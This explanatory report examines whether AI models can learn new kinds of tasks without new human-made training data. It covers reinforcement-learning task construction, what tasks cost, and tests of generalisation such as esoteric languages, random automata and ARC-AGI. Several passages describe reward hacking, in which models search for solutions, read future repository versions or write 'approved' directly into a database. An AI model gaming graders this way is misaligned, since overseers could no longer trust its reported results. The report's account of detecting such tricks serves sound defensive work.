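# Can AI models learn new kinds of tasks without new human-made training data, and what does this limit for automated AI research?

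## What counts as a new task, and what counts as human-curated data?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one fragment at a time. Developers build it by adjusting billions of numerical parameters, using data that has come mostly from people. At first this data was books, code and web pages, and later it included exercises with an answer key or a test attached. Researchers disagree about whether models can learn kinds of work for which nobody has prepared such exercises. The answer matters most for the plan to hand AI research over to AI systems, because research often involves work that no one has done before. If models need new human-made exercises for every new kind of work, the speed of automated research will depend on how quickly people can make them.

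"New" and "human-made" both need pinning down before anyone can answer, and that takes some knowledge of how training works.

### Two stages of training

In the first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's parameters so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. The AI company Reflection trained its model Beam this way on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to the Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). This stage produces a base model, which has most of the finished system's knowledge but only continues text.

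The second stage is reinforcement learning, or trial and error. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. When the grader can check the outcome against tests or a known answer, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Beam made more than 100 million attempts in four weeks. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports an early example. A base model practised on problems with checkable answers and saw no human-written reasoning during this stage. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

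In practice, most developers also train models to imitate selected demonstrations, before or after reinforcement learning. A model trained by prediction can only learn from text that already exists, so someone or something must have written a worked solution. Reinforcement learning also needs a problem and a way to recognise a good answer, but the model can produce the solution itself. The hope that models might stop needing human data rests entirely on this difference between prediction and reinforcement learning.

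### The parts of a task

Chris Barber and JS Denain of the research group Epoch AI interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at the start-ups that build training tasks for them. Barber and Denain define a task as a prompt that sets a goal for the model, plus a grader that determines whether, or how far, the model achieved it. The environment is the setting in which the model acts.

A developer can turn a past bug fix into a training task. For example, a volunteer might fix a calendar program that shows the wrong weekday in leap years and add a few unit tests, which are small programs that run the code on fixed inputs and check the results against the correct ones. The complaint about the weekday becomes the problem statement. The program's repository stores its code with a record of every change, so a snapshot from just before the fix can serve as the environment. The unit tests become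 the grader and stay hidden from the model, and the volunteer's fix becomes the reference fix.

The model reads the complaint, searches the code, edits it and submits. The grader then checks that the tests that used to fail now pass and that the tests that used to pass still do. *SWE-bench* (2023) established this method for measuring models, and developers later adopted it for training them. The *Sage-A1.5* (2026) pipeline adds the hidden tests to the environment only after the model has finished, so the model cannot read them.

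The reference fix is used to show that the task works, not for scoring. The pipeline in *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) requires the reference fix to pass the tests and an empty submission to fail them. This check and some filters for code quality reduced about 236,000 recorded changes to between 30,000 and 60,000 tasks.

A task can pass that check and still be flawed. The complaint may be so vague that the tests accept one reasonable repair and reject another, or the tests may be so weak that a partial repair passes. Reflection used models to look for both faults, for example by writing deliberately wrong fixes to see whether they would pass. This checking is worthwhile because training reinforces whatever the grader accepts, including tricks that earn a high score without doing the job (reward hacking).

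Barber and Denain also describe tasks outside software. In a copy of the Airbnb website, the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom flat for certain dates. In a copy of Excel, the grader compares the model's pivot table with a reference solution. For work with no single right answer, the grader is often a second model that scores the work against a rubric.

### One update, step by step

A common way of turning scores into learning is group relative policy optimisation, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt *i* receives a score *r*. Its advantage *A* measures how far that score lies above or below the group's average:

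*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose two of eight attempts at the calendar bug pass. The scores are two ones and six zeros, so the mean is 0.25. The standard deviation, computed over all eight attempts as in *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026), is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The procedure then raises the probability of the tokens the model wrote in the two successful attempts and lowers it for the other six, in proportion to these numbers. It doesn't identify which edit fixed the bug, so every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. Training separates useful habits from accidental ones only over many tasks.

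| Successes in 8 attempts | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success gets a large positive advantage, and a rare failure on an easy task gets a large negative one. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, 2026) discards such groups.

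How often this happens depends on the pass rate, the share of attempts that the grader accepts. If the pass rate is *p*, a group of *n* attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a group of 64, that probability is about 73% at a pass rate of 2%. At a pass rate of 0.01%, it is under 1%, and the model would need about ten thousand attempts to get one success. Groups are often smaller than 64. DeepSeek-R1 and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) both used 16 attempts per prompt, and the K2 Team used between 8 and 128 depending on the subject.

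So this kind of training relies on tasks that the model can already sometimes do. Several task builders whom Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested retiring a task once the model passes about 70% of the time. Reflection began with several million candidate tasks and kept nearly one million, throwing out those on which almost all attempts failed or almost all succeeded.

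Reinforcement learning can make a model more reliable at tasks it already solves occasionally, and it can also extend the range of tasks the model can solve. When the K2 Team trained a model on office work, its pass rate rose from 73.3% to 89.3%, and they attribute most of the gain to improved reliability. But the share of tasks that none of 32 attempts solved also fell, from 9.3% to 1.9%, so the range of tasks it could solve grew too.

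In a controlled experiment, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained very small models on artificial arithmetic story problems of two to ten steps. Reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 steps, just past what the models knew, raised the share of problems they could solve within 128 attempts, even on problems of up to 20 steps. Practice on problems the models had already mastered made them more reliable on those problems but didn't extend what they could solve. Reinforcement learning can therefore extend the range of problems a model can solve, provided that a person or an automated system keeps supplying problems just beyond that range.

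Training can also work when a model's pass rate starts at zero. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave a model programming puzzles that it failed in all of 128 attempts, and pass-or-fail training did not help. They then scored each program by the fraction of test cases it passed, and switched back to pass-or-fail scoring after this warm-up. The model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 further steps, then jumped to solving nearly all of them. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that finer scoring had a similar effect on behaviour that was very improbable in the base model. The method therefore needs some attempts to score higher than others. Outright successes usually provide this difference, but partial credit can too. Partial credit requires someone to supply a grader that can tell a near miss from a hopeless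 attempt, and its scores must reward progress towards the real goal.

### Four grades of novelty

Much of the disagreement about whether models can do "new" tasks comes from people meaning different things by "new". This section distinguishes four grades of newness.

The mildest form of novelty is a **new instance** of a kind of task the model has practised, such as another bug in another calendar program. In a mathematical example from *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a model practises counting the rectangles inside a regular octagon and is then given a twelve-sided figure. The boundary between one kind of task and another is partly a matter of taste. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), training raised a coding agent's pass rate on unseen bugs from 33.3% to 44.4% in repositories where it had practised, and from 28.9% to 40.0% in repositories where it had not. Both gains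 are 11.1 percentage points, which suggests that an unfamiliar repository alone doesn't amount to a new kind of task.

A **new combination** is a task that combines skills the model learned separately. For example, *OMEGA* trains models to find the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and to find the roots of polynomials, then tests them on finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.

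In a **new domain or environment**, the subject or the tools are unfamiliar. For example, a model that has practised only on code repositories might have to file expenses in a company's accounting system. *RL Grokking Recipe* provides a purer example, with puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming notation for the puzzles that appears in no earlier text. The paper argues that the strategies needed to solve them are unusual too. But the puzzles' logic resembles finite-state machines, a standard topic in computer science, so the model has some relevant background.

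The most demanding grade is a **new concept**, one absent from all training data. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an "Einstein Test" for this, as Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports. A system would be trained only on knowledge available up to 1911, to see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *Introducing talkie* describes a more modest test, already run on models like talkie, which was trained only on text from before 1931. The models were tested in the programming language Python, with a few sample functions in the prompt to learn from. In one success, a model decoded a cipher that shifts every letter by five places, by taking the encoding function and changing a plus to a minus. Python was new to the model, but ciphers were not, and using a concept shown in the prompt is much easier than inventing one.

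All four grades depend on which data one compares the task with. A task may be new relative to the second-stage exercises but familiar from the first stage. *OMEGA* includes problems that call for a change of method, such as counting every arrangement and subtracting the forbidden ones after practice in listing cases one by one. The exercises don't cover that method, but any textbook on counting does. Small experiments can measure how much earlier exposure is enough. In another of their experiments, Zhang and colleagues varied how often simple problems in a certain story setting appeared during text prediction. When these problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the data, later reinforcement learning failed to extend the models' skill to that setting. At 1% it succeeded, even on the longest problems. These percentages come from tiny models and artificial stories, so they should not be applied to a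 system trained on trillions of tokens. But the result suggests that a domain people would ordinarily call new may already appear in a model's training data often enough for reinforcement learning to work there.

### Human-curated data and its three shortages

Human-curated data consists of tasks, solutions, test cases, demonstrations and rubrics that people wrote or checked for training. Some cases are hard to classify. With the calendar bug, the volunteer wrote the repair and the tests for the program's users, and software could turn them into a task without anyone checking it. That task would not count as human-curated, even though it could not exist without the volunteer's work. *DeepSeek-R1* dispensed with human reasoning but still relied on reference answers and test cases. When a developer announces training "without human data", people may have stopped supplying only part of the task.

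Forethought's essay *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026) distinguishes shortages of quantity, quality and coverage, and credits the distinction to Herbie Bradley. Quantity means more data of a kind one already has, such as more coding environments at the same level of difficulty. Quality means data that teaches the same skills to a higher standard, such as an expert's step-by-step solutions to hard problems. Coverage means data on skills and knowledge that are missing from the existing data. For example, a collection might hold thousands of finished financial models in Excel but no record of anyone building one.

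More data mostly adds new instances, which are the easiest thing for a machine to produce. A program that draws polygons, for example, can draw any number of them. Missing coverage of new domains and new concepts is harder to make up for, because the model's pass rate on them is likely to start near zero. When every attempt at a task fails, the advantage is zero for each attempt and the model has nothing to learn from.

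The question, more precisely, is which of the four grades of novelty a model can still reach through further training if people write no new tasks, solutions or tests. The model has already learned from human writing and can still use the code, texts and tests that people have produced so far.

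## What do people still supply when a model is taught a new kind of work?

To teach a model work it does badly, developers usually build or buy training tasks for that work. An industry now sells these tasks. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, counted more than 35 companies selling reinforcement learning environments in January 2026. A month later, Scale AI, an older supplier of training data, told Kantrowitz (2026) that more than half of its training work involved reinforcement learning.

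### From a weakness to a finished task

Suppose a developer wants its model to file expense claims in a company's accounting software. Someone first has to notice that the model does this badly. Public benchmarks expose many weaknesses, and Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* that laboratories pay thousands to millions of dollars for new data that closely resembles a popular benchmark. Other weaknesses appear when people try a model on real work. Mercor recruits professionals to write and grade training material. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), says in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company tests models on its clients' own workflows to find where more practice would help. People decide which failures are worth fixing, though software can run and score the tests.

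Next, someone who knows the job has to describe it, including which receipts the software needs, who approves a large claim, and what a finished claim looks like. Kourabi and Patel report that laboratories hire contractors from that profession, typically for at least three months. Some of the work is very narrow. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel notes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that suppliers advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, and for lawyers to write realistic merger reviews.

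Software engineers then build the environment, a copy of the accounting software where the model can practise without touching real accounts. Kourabi and Patel report that a simple copy of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One person told Barber and Denain that a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack, the office messaging service, costs around $300,000. Builders often let a model write the copy, but a laboratory researcher complained that this tends to produce buggy websites that are useless for training.

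Making training tasks from code repositories takes much less new human work, because programmers have already written the problem descriptions and the tests. Few office jobs leave a comparable public record. One pipeline that Kourabi and Patel describe turned 450,000 proposed code changes into 21,336 tasks, with a model writing the installation steps.

For most other work, an expert writes the instruction, an example solution and the rules for scoring. A program can check whether an expense claim has the right amount and the right approver. If the task also includes writing a memo to defend a disputed claim, the grader needs a rubric. In January 2026 people still wrote most rubrics, although a few companies were trying to have models write them. A model then applies the rubric to every attempt, so the expert doesn't have to judge thousands of attempts individually.

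Builders set a task's difficulty by measuring how often a model passes it. If the model never passes, the task may be hard or impossible. One founder told Barber and Denain that such a task is safe to use only if a second person has solved it without seeing the answer. Builders also want a range of difficulty, with pass rates of 0% on some tasks, 5% on some and 30% on others, so that the hardest become learnable as training goes on.

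Finally, the builder checks for reward hacking. A model may search the web for the solution, or read later versions of a repository that already contain the fix. In the accounting example, it might write "approved" straight into the database. Models find these tricks by trial and error, and the builder has to recognise them and repair the grader. Interviewees called resistance to reward hacking the most important mark of quality, and one founder said achieving it takes many rounds of checking.

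Expert checking doesn't catch everything. Human programmers had reviewed the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a version of the SWE-bench coding test. OpenAI stopped using it after finding substantial faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined, according to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the data industry. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees called quality control the main obstacle to making more tasks. Supervisors have to motivate contractors and make sure they aren't quietly handing the work to a language model. Huxiu also relays reports that suppliers pay experts to put their names to synthetic data. Some of what laboratories buy as human work is therefore probably machine work, though nobody outside the trade can tell how much.

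### What a task costs

Barber and Denain published their interviews with 18 people in early 2026, nine conducted by conversation and nine in writing. Many of the interviewees sell environments. Several agreed that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though a very complex software task can, in rare cases, cost $20,000. Buyers pay four to five times as much for exclusive access to a task. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising that rate in October, at which $2,000 buys five hours of a lawyer's time.

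Barber and Denain set these prices against about $2,400 of computing per task. The figure comes from Mechanize, a start-up that sells hand-built tasks. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, worked it out in three steps:

- 500,000 tokens per attempt × $15 per million tokens = $7.50
- $7.50 × 64 attempts = $480 per training run
- $480 × 5 training runs = $2,400

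This was a forecast, made in August 2025 for a year ahead. Attempts at the time ran to about 100,000 tokens, which gives $480 per task instead of $2,400. The $15 price is what customers paid for Grok 4. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objects in the comments on his *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) that such prices can easily be three times what the computing costs a developer. The figure of 64 attempts is also doubtful, because Erdil and colleagues attribute it to DeepSeek-R1, which used 16 attempts per prompt. With 16, their method gives $600.

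For a collection of 10,000 tasks, the writing costs between $2 million and $20 million. The cost of training on them depends heavily on whose estimate one uses:

| Computing per task | Training on 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|
| $2,400, forecast by Erdil and colleagues | $24 million |
| $600, the same forecast with 16 attempts | $6 million |
| $10 to $1,000, Greenblatt's range for hard software tasks | $100,000 to $10 million |

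Environments can add a lot to the cost. If each copied application supports 200 tasks, the collection needs 50 applications, which cost $1 million to $15 million depending on the price of each. So the human work for each task costs about as much as the computing, and may cost more.

Tasks look much cheaper when compared with a laboratory's whole computing budget, because most computing is used for other things, such as experiments and text prediction. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion. The investment firm Wing, in *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, estimates that Anthropic was paying tens of millions of dollars a year for coding and computer-use environments, which would be at most about 2% of that computing bill. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on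 such environments over a year, which would still be only about a quarter of the 2025 computing bill, and computing budgets have grown since.

Figures from the second half of 2026 show that the trade is growing fast, but they don't separate environments from other data. Mercor took in $614 million in the first six months of the year, 70% more than a year earlier, and 91% of it came from model developers. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, relays these numbers from the news site The Information, which also reports that about two-thirds of revenue goes to contractors. Mercor alone therefore paid human experts roughly $400 million in half a year. In November, it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. The six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to a Forbes estimate in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors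 to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

Foody also says that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on employee salaries. Those salaries don't include pay for Mercor's experts, who are contractors. Mercor pays them from a separate and much larger budget, so the comparison doesn't show that models now do most of the work of making training data.

### Are the experts scarce?

Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several leading AI companies. He told Transformer that human expertise severely limits this work and that rushing it just produces "slop" (*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, July 2026). His company makes tasks that train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. Writing these tasks takes skilled red-teamers, people who attack systems to find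 their weak points, and McIntyre said there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire."

A founder whom Barber and Denain interviewed disagreed, saying that finding experts "isn't that hard" and that managing them is the difficult part. Both views can be right for different parts of the market, because the supply of experts is a tight limit in some subjects and hardly a limit in others. There are few first-rate red-teamers but a great many accountants, and Mercor counts more than five million experts in its network.

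In *Sweatshop data is over*, Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) of Mechanize make a stronger claim. They argue that the bottleneck to AI progress is now experts' tacit knowledge, which experts use but can't write down. Their example is an infrastructure engineer, who must build systems that grow without trouble, resist attack and keep running when parts fail. A test that only checks whether the system works today misses most of this. They conclude that full-time specialists, working for months, must replace casual contractors.

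The example is a good one, but Mechanize sells this kind of labour-intensive task, and its essay ends with a job advertisement. Its price forecast also looks too high so far. Erdil and colleagues expected laboratories to be paying a few thousand dollars per task by about August 2026, but early that year most tasks still cost $2,000 or less. Greenblatt, who doesn't sell tasks, thought the forecast was at least ten times too high for the average environment. According to MBI Deep Dives' *Rethinking the Data Moat*, he has since argued that environments improved over the past two years mostly because laboratories learned what to build and used enormous amounts of AI labour to build it. A later section ("Can machines write the tasks and the tests?") covers how far machines can take over this work.

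### What the buying implies

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel infers from this spending that laboratories expect their models to keep generalising poorly. People don't need to rehearse every program they might one day use, he argues. If models were about to learn on the job the way people do, teaching them Excel in advance would be pointless, and a laboratory would not need to teach a model PowerPoint to automate AI research.

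The inference deserves some weight, because laboratories can see unpublished results from their own training runs. But buying tasks can be worthwhile even when models generalise well. As an invented example, suppose that practice on other office software has already brought a model to an 80% pass rate on expense claims, and that 500 dedicated tasks would raise it to 90%. Each task costs $2,000 to write and $2,400 to train on, for a total of $2.2 million. If customers file 100 million claims a year through the model, the tasks cost about two cents per claim over one year, and ten million more claims succeed. The purchase is clearly worthwhile, even though most of the model's skill came from practice on other software.

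In his 2026 essay, Patel considers an objection of this kind and accepts that developers can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions. He replies that most jobs depend on skills too local to teach in advance. He recalls a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train a model to do that. That may be true, but the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and nobody will build a training programme for every such detail. This is a serious point about what models need in order to replace workers. However, it concerns work for which nobody buys tasks, so the number of tasks bought is not evidence for or against it.

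The PowerPoint argument is weaker. AI companies sell their models to consultants and accountants as well as using them for research, so they have a commercial reason to teach office skills. A purchase that pays for itself within a few months is also weak evidence of how well a laboratory expects its models to learn three years from now.

Laboratories' purchases of training data do count against perfect transfer. Huxiu reports that Chinese laboratories have begun to measure their return on purchased data by comparing training runs with and without it, and to blacklist suppliers whose data is messy. If dedicated tasks added nothing, these comparisons would soon show it and the market would shrink. But the spending is too small relative to laboratories' budgets to show much more than that. Greenblatt calculates that $1 billion would buy a million environments at $1,000 each, which is about 1,250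 for each of the roughly 800 American occupations that Foody counts. A large laboratory could afford this whether its models badly needed every task or gained only a little from each.

The purchase figures are also least informative about AI research. Google DeepMind buys machine-learning tasks from outside, according to Kourabi and Patel, but Barber and Denain found that laboratories are building more environments themselves, partly because their own staff are the experts in AI research. People still supply those tasks, but the laboratories pay for them through payroll, so the cost doesn't appear in suppliers' revenue.

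## How well do models handle tasks unlike those they were trained on?

Purchases of training data are weak evidence of how well a model's skills transfer to new tasks. A more direct test is to give models tasks they are unlikely to have been trained on. Researchers have created such tasks in four main ways: changing the rules of a familiar task, generating tasks at random, inventing puzzles and games, and choosing problems whose answers nobody had published. Scores on these tests range from near zero to near perfect, and some of the lowest were surpassed within a few months.

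### Why it is hard to know that a task is new

Leading developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't check whether a model has already seen a problem. Once someone posts a test problem and its solution on the web, the next model may learn both when it trains on web text. Laboratories also buy data that closely resembles popular benchmarks, as Nathan Lambert reported. A model trained on these near-copies may score well even though a search of its training data would find none of the exact test questions.

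A model's output sometimes reveals what was in its training data. Models receive the ARC-AGI puzzles as grids of numbers, each of which stands for a colour by convention. According to *arc prize 2025 refinement loops drive ai reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of the organisers' analysis, some models used the right colours without being given the convention. Their training data almost certainly included ARC material. The organisers' technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), concluded that models still reasoned well only where they had the relevant knowledge, and that this had led to new forms of contamination.

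Comparing published problems with new ones can expose memorisation, but only if the two sets are equally hard. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) tested models on designing finite automata, simple machines that read a string one letter at a time and accept or reject it. The models answered every factual question about automata correctly and solved 84–90% of 90 published design problems, but they solved about 21–59% of 180 newly generated ones. The gap could be due to memorised solutions or to the new problems being harder.

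### Familiar tasks with changed rules

Researchers can avoid part of this difficulty by changing one rule of a well-known task, which leaves the reasoning much the same but makes the memorised answers wrong. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) used this method on tasks including addition in base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten. For example, 47 + 35 is 82 in ordinary arithmetic and 83 in base 9. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, was nearly perfect at ordinary two-digit addition but much worse in base 9. The models tested usually still beat chance under the changed rules, so they had learned something general, but much of their apparent skill depended on the familiar version of the task.

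Later models have shown the same weakness. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two small models, after reinforcement learning, on problems whose premises contradicted what the models had learned. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the larger model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the smaller one, and the models often repeated what they had learned instead of using the premise. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six much stronger models on questions about the consequences of hypothetical changes to the world. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best but remained far from perfect, and all six models did better on scientific and technical scenarios than on others. These questions have no single right answer, so a low score is harder to interpret than a wrong answer in arithmetic.

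Programming allows a cleaner comparison. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) took 80 short problems that the best models solve every time in Python or JavaScript, and asked the models to solve them in five esoteric languages, which hobbyists invented as jokes or puzzles. One of these, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, most of which move along a row of memory cells or change the number in a cell. The models solved between 0% and 11% of the problems in the esoteric languages.

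Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) reported different results. Models could edit files and run their programs before submitting them, and GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems across four of the five languages.

The strongest agents succeeded largely by avoiding the unfamiliar languages. They wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck directly, which failed the tests. It then wrote a Python generator that produced 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed. In Python, the model could name each memory cell and reuse working pieces of code instead of tracking every position itself. When the researchers forbade this method, GPT-5.4 went from solving 79 of 80 Brainfuck problems to solving 29, and Opus 4.6 went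 from 64 to 27.

Weaker agents did not come up with the method, so the researchers gave it to them, either as written advice alone or as that advice plus a small library of Python helper functions that contained no solutions.

| Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80 | Alone | With written advice | With advice and helper code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
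| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |

Knowing the idea made almost no difference. Two of the three agents could not build the tools it requires. This difference in ability barely shows up on ordinary coding tests. On SWE-bench Verified, the best and worst of the six agents tested were 6.6 percentage points apart, compared with 88.4 points on the esoteric languages.

For someone who wants a working program, 99.7% is the relevant figure. Human programmers also translate unfamiliar problems into familiar ones. But this method requires a familiar language that can generate the unfamiliar one, and an interpreter that immediately shows whether the result runs. An agent learning a company's unwritten rules for approving expenses has neither. The score of 29 out of 80 is a better guide to how much GPT-5.4 could do directly in a language it had rarely practised.

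### Languages drawn at random

Esoteric languages are rare in training data but not absent from it. Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025), in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, tried to avoid familiar material by drawing very simple artificial languages at random. A finite automaton with three states defines each language. With each letter it reads, the automaton moves to a state and outputs 1 if the string so far belongs to the language and 0 if it doesn't.

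In one of these languages, *a* counts as 0, *b* as 1 and *c* as 2, and a string belongs if its total is divisible by 3. The automaton only has to keep track of the remainder. With the string *bacbbc* it works as follows:

| Letter | *b* | *a* | *c* | *b* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total so far | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Remainder (hidden) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ? |

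The model sees the letters and outputs, written as b0a0c1b0b0c, and has to supply the last output, which is 0. A crude shortcut is to find an earlier *c* that came after an output of 0 and copy the output that followed it. Here that gives 1, which is wrong. An output of 0 can mean a remainder of 1 or 2, and *c* brings the total to a multiple of 3 only when the remainder is 1.

The actual test strings have 30 letters, which gives the shortcut far more to copy from. A small program that matches up to five preceding symbols got 93.5% of the answers right, compared with 83.6% for GPT-5. Even a program that checked every possible three-state automaton got only 96.4%, because the visible outputs don't always determine the answer. In a second task, the model saw 30 examples and then had to complete a string so that it belonged to a language. GPT-5 got 77.9% right, compared with 91.7% for the matching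 program.

The researchers then told GPT-5 that a three-state automaton produced the outputs. Its score on the first task rose to 96.7%, equal to that of the exhaustive search. On the second task, a different description of the structure brought its score to 87.5%, still below that of the matching program. So GPT-5 could do the reasoning the first task required, but it didn't identify the type of puzzle on its own.

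Gupta and colleagues conclude that models have learned particular languages without acquiring a general theory of language. An earlier version, *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Reveal Limits of LLMs*, listed by the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, reached much the same conclusion. The effect of the hint suggests this conclusion is too strong, at least for reasoning models. The experiment also included no model newer than GPT-5, released in August 2025, and no model could run code. Only 78,786 three-state automata exist, so a current coding agent could probably write the exhaustive search if it guessed that an automaton was involved.

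### Puzzles and games without instructions

The best-known tests of how models handle new tasks are the ARC-AGI series, devised by François Chollet. In the first two versions, the model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entries in the ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 24.03% in 2025 and 91.25% in 2026.

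ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games with no instructions. The model receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a list of permitted actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). It has to find out by trial what the objects are, what its actions do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions the model takes with the number taken by people playing for the first time, and 100% means the model completed every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

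ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, keeps some of the games unpublished. Scores on those games rose very quickly:

| Model, 2026 | Standard set-up | With reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, March | 0.51% | – |
| GPT-5.5, spring | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.78% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
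| GPT-6.2 Astra, December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December | 81.2% | – |

The early scores come from Zeng and colleagues and from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the December scores come from Faisal. GPT-6 Astra's scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which also reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

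The two columns differ in what the model can remember. In the standard set-up, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. In the second column, the developer's software also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. The standard set-up is fairer for comparing companies, but the second column is more informative about whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game at all, because people who play the games also remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

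Set-up accounts for a surprising amount of the earlier failure too. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blamed GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on the loss of its reasoning between moves. Tripling the score still leaves it at about 40% at most, whether one starts from the 7.78% on unpublished games or the 13.33% the model scored on public ones. Zeng and colleagues got much further with a procedure of their own. They made the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything it had observed so far, and plan its moves inside it. With this procedure and no further training, GPT-5.6 reached 95.35% on the public games. (Games that went badly got a second run with more reasoning, and the better score counted.)

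Most of the ability was therefore already in the model, and people supplied the method. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra did something similar without being told to. ARC Prize found that it recorded the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own and used that notation to plan. With the random languages and Brainfuck, too, models that failed could often succeed once someone gave them a suitable description of the problem or the tools to solve it. Stronger models increasingly find these for themselves.

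It is less certain how new the games were to Astra. The test games are unpublished, so it can't simply have memorised them. But OpenAI doesn't disclose what Astra was trained on, and training on thousands of other games with hidden rules might teach a general routine for exploring them. An unpublished game would then be a new instance of a familiar kind of task. More is known about how the competition entries were trained. The agent in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard with a freely available model and no internet access. No weights were trained on the test games, and the agent learned each game through notes and scripts it kept in files. However, one of the two submissions chosen for final scoring in each competition used weights from additional reinforcement learning.

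ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but points out that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, accepts that the advance is genuine. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he argues that the key unknown is how robust the ability is, and he expects it to work best where answers can be checked. His doubt is fair, because the player can see when a level is complete in every game, but it is often unclear when a task in an office job or a research project is complete. Still, the rise from under 1% to nearly 100% in six months is strong evidence that models can learn the rules of an unfamiliar environment.

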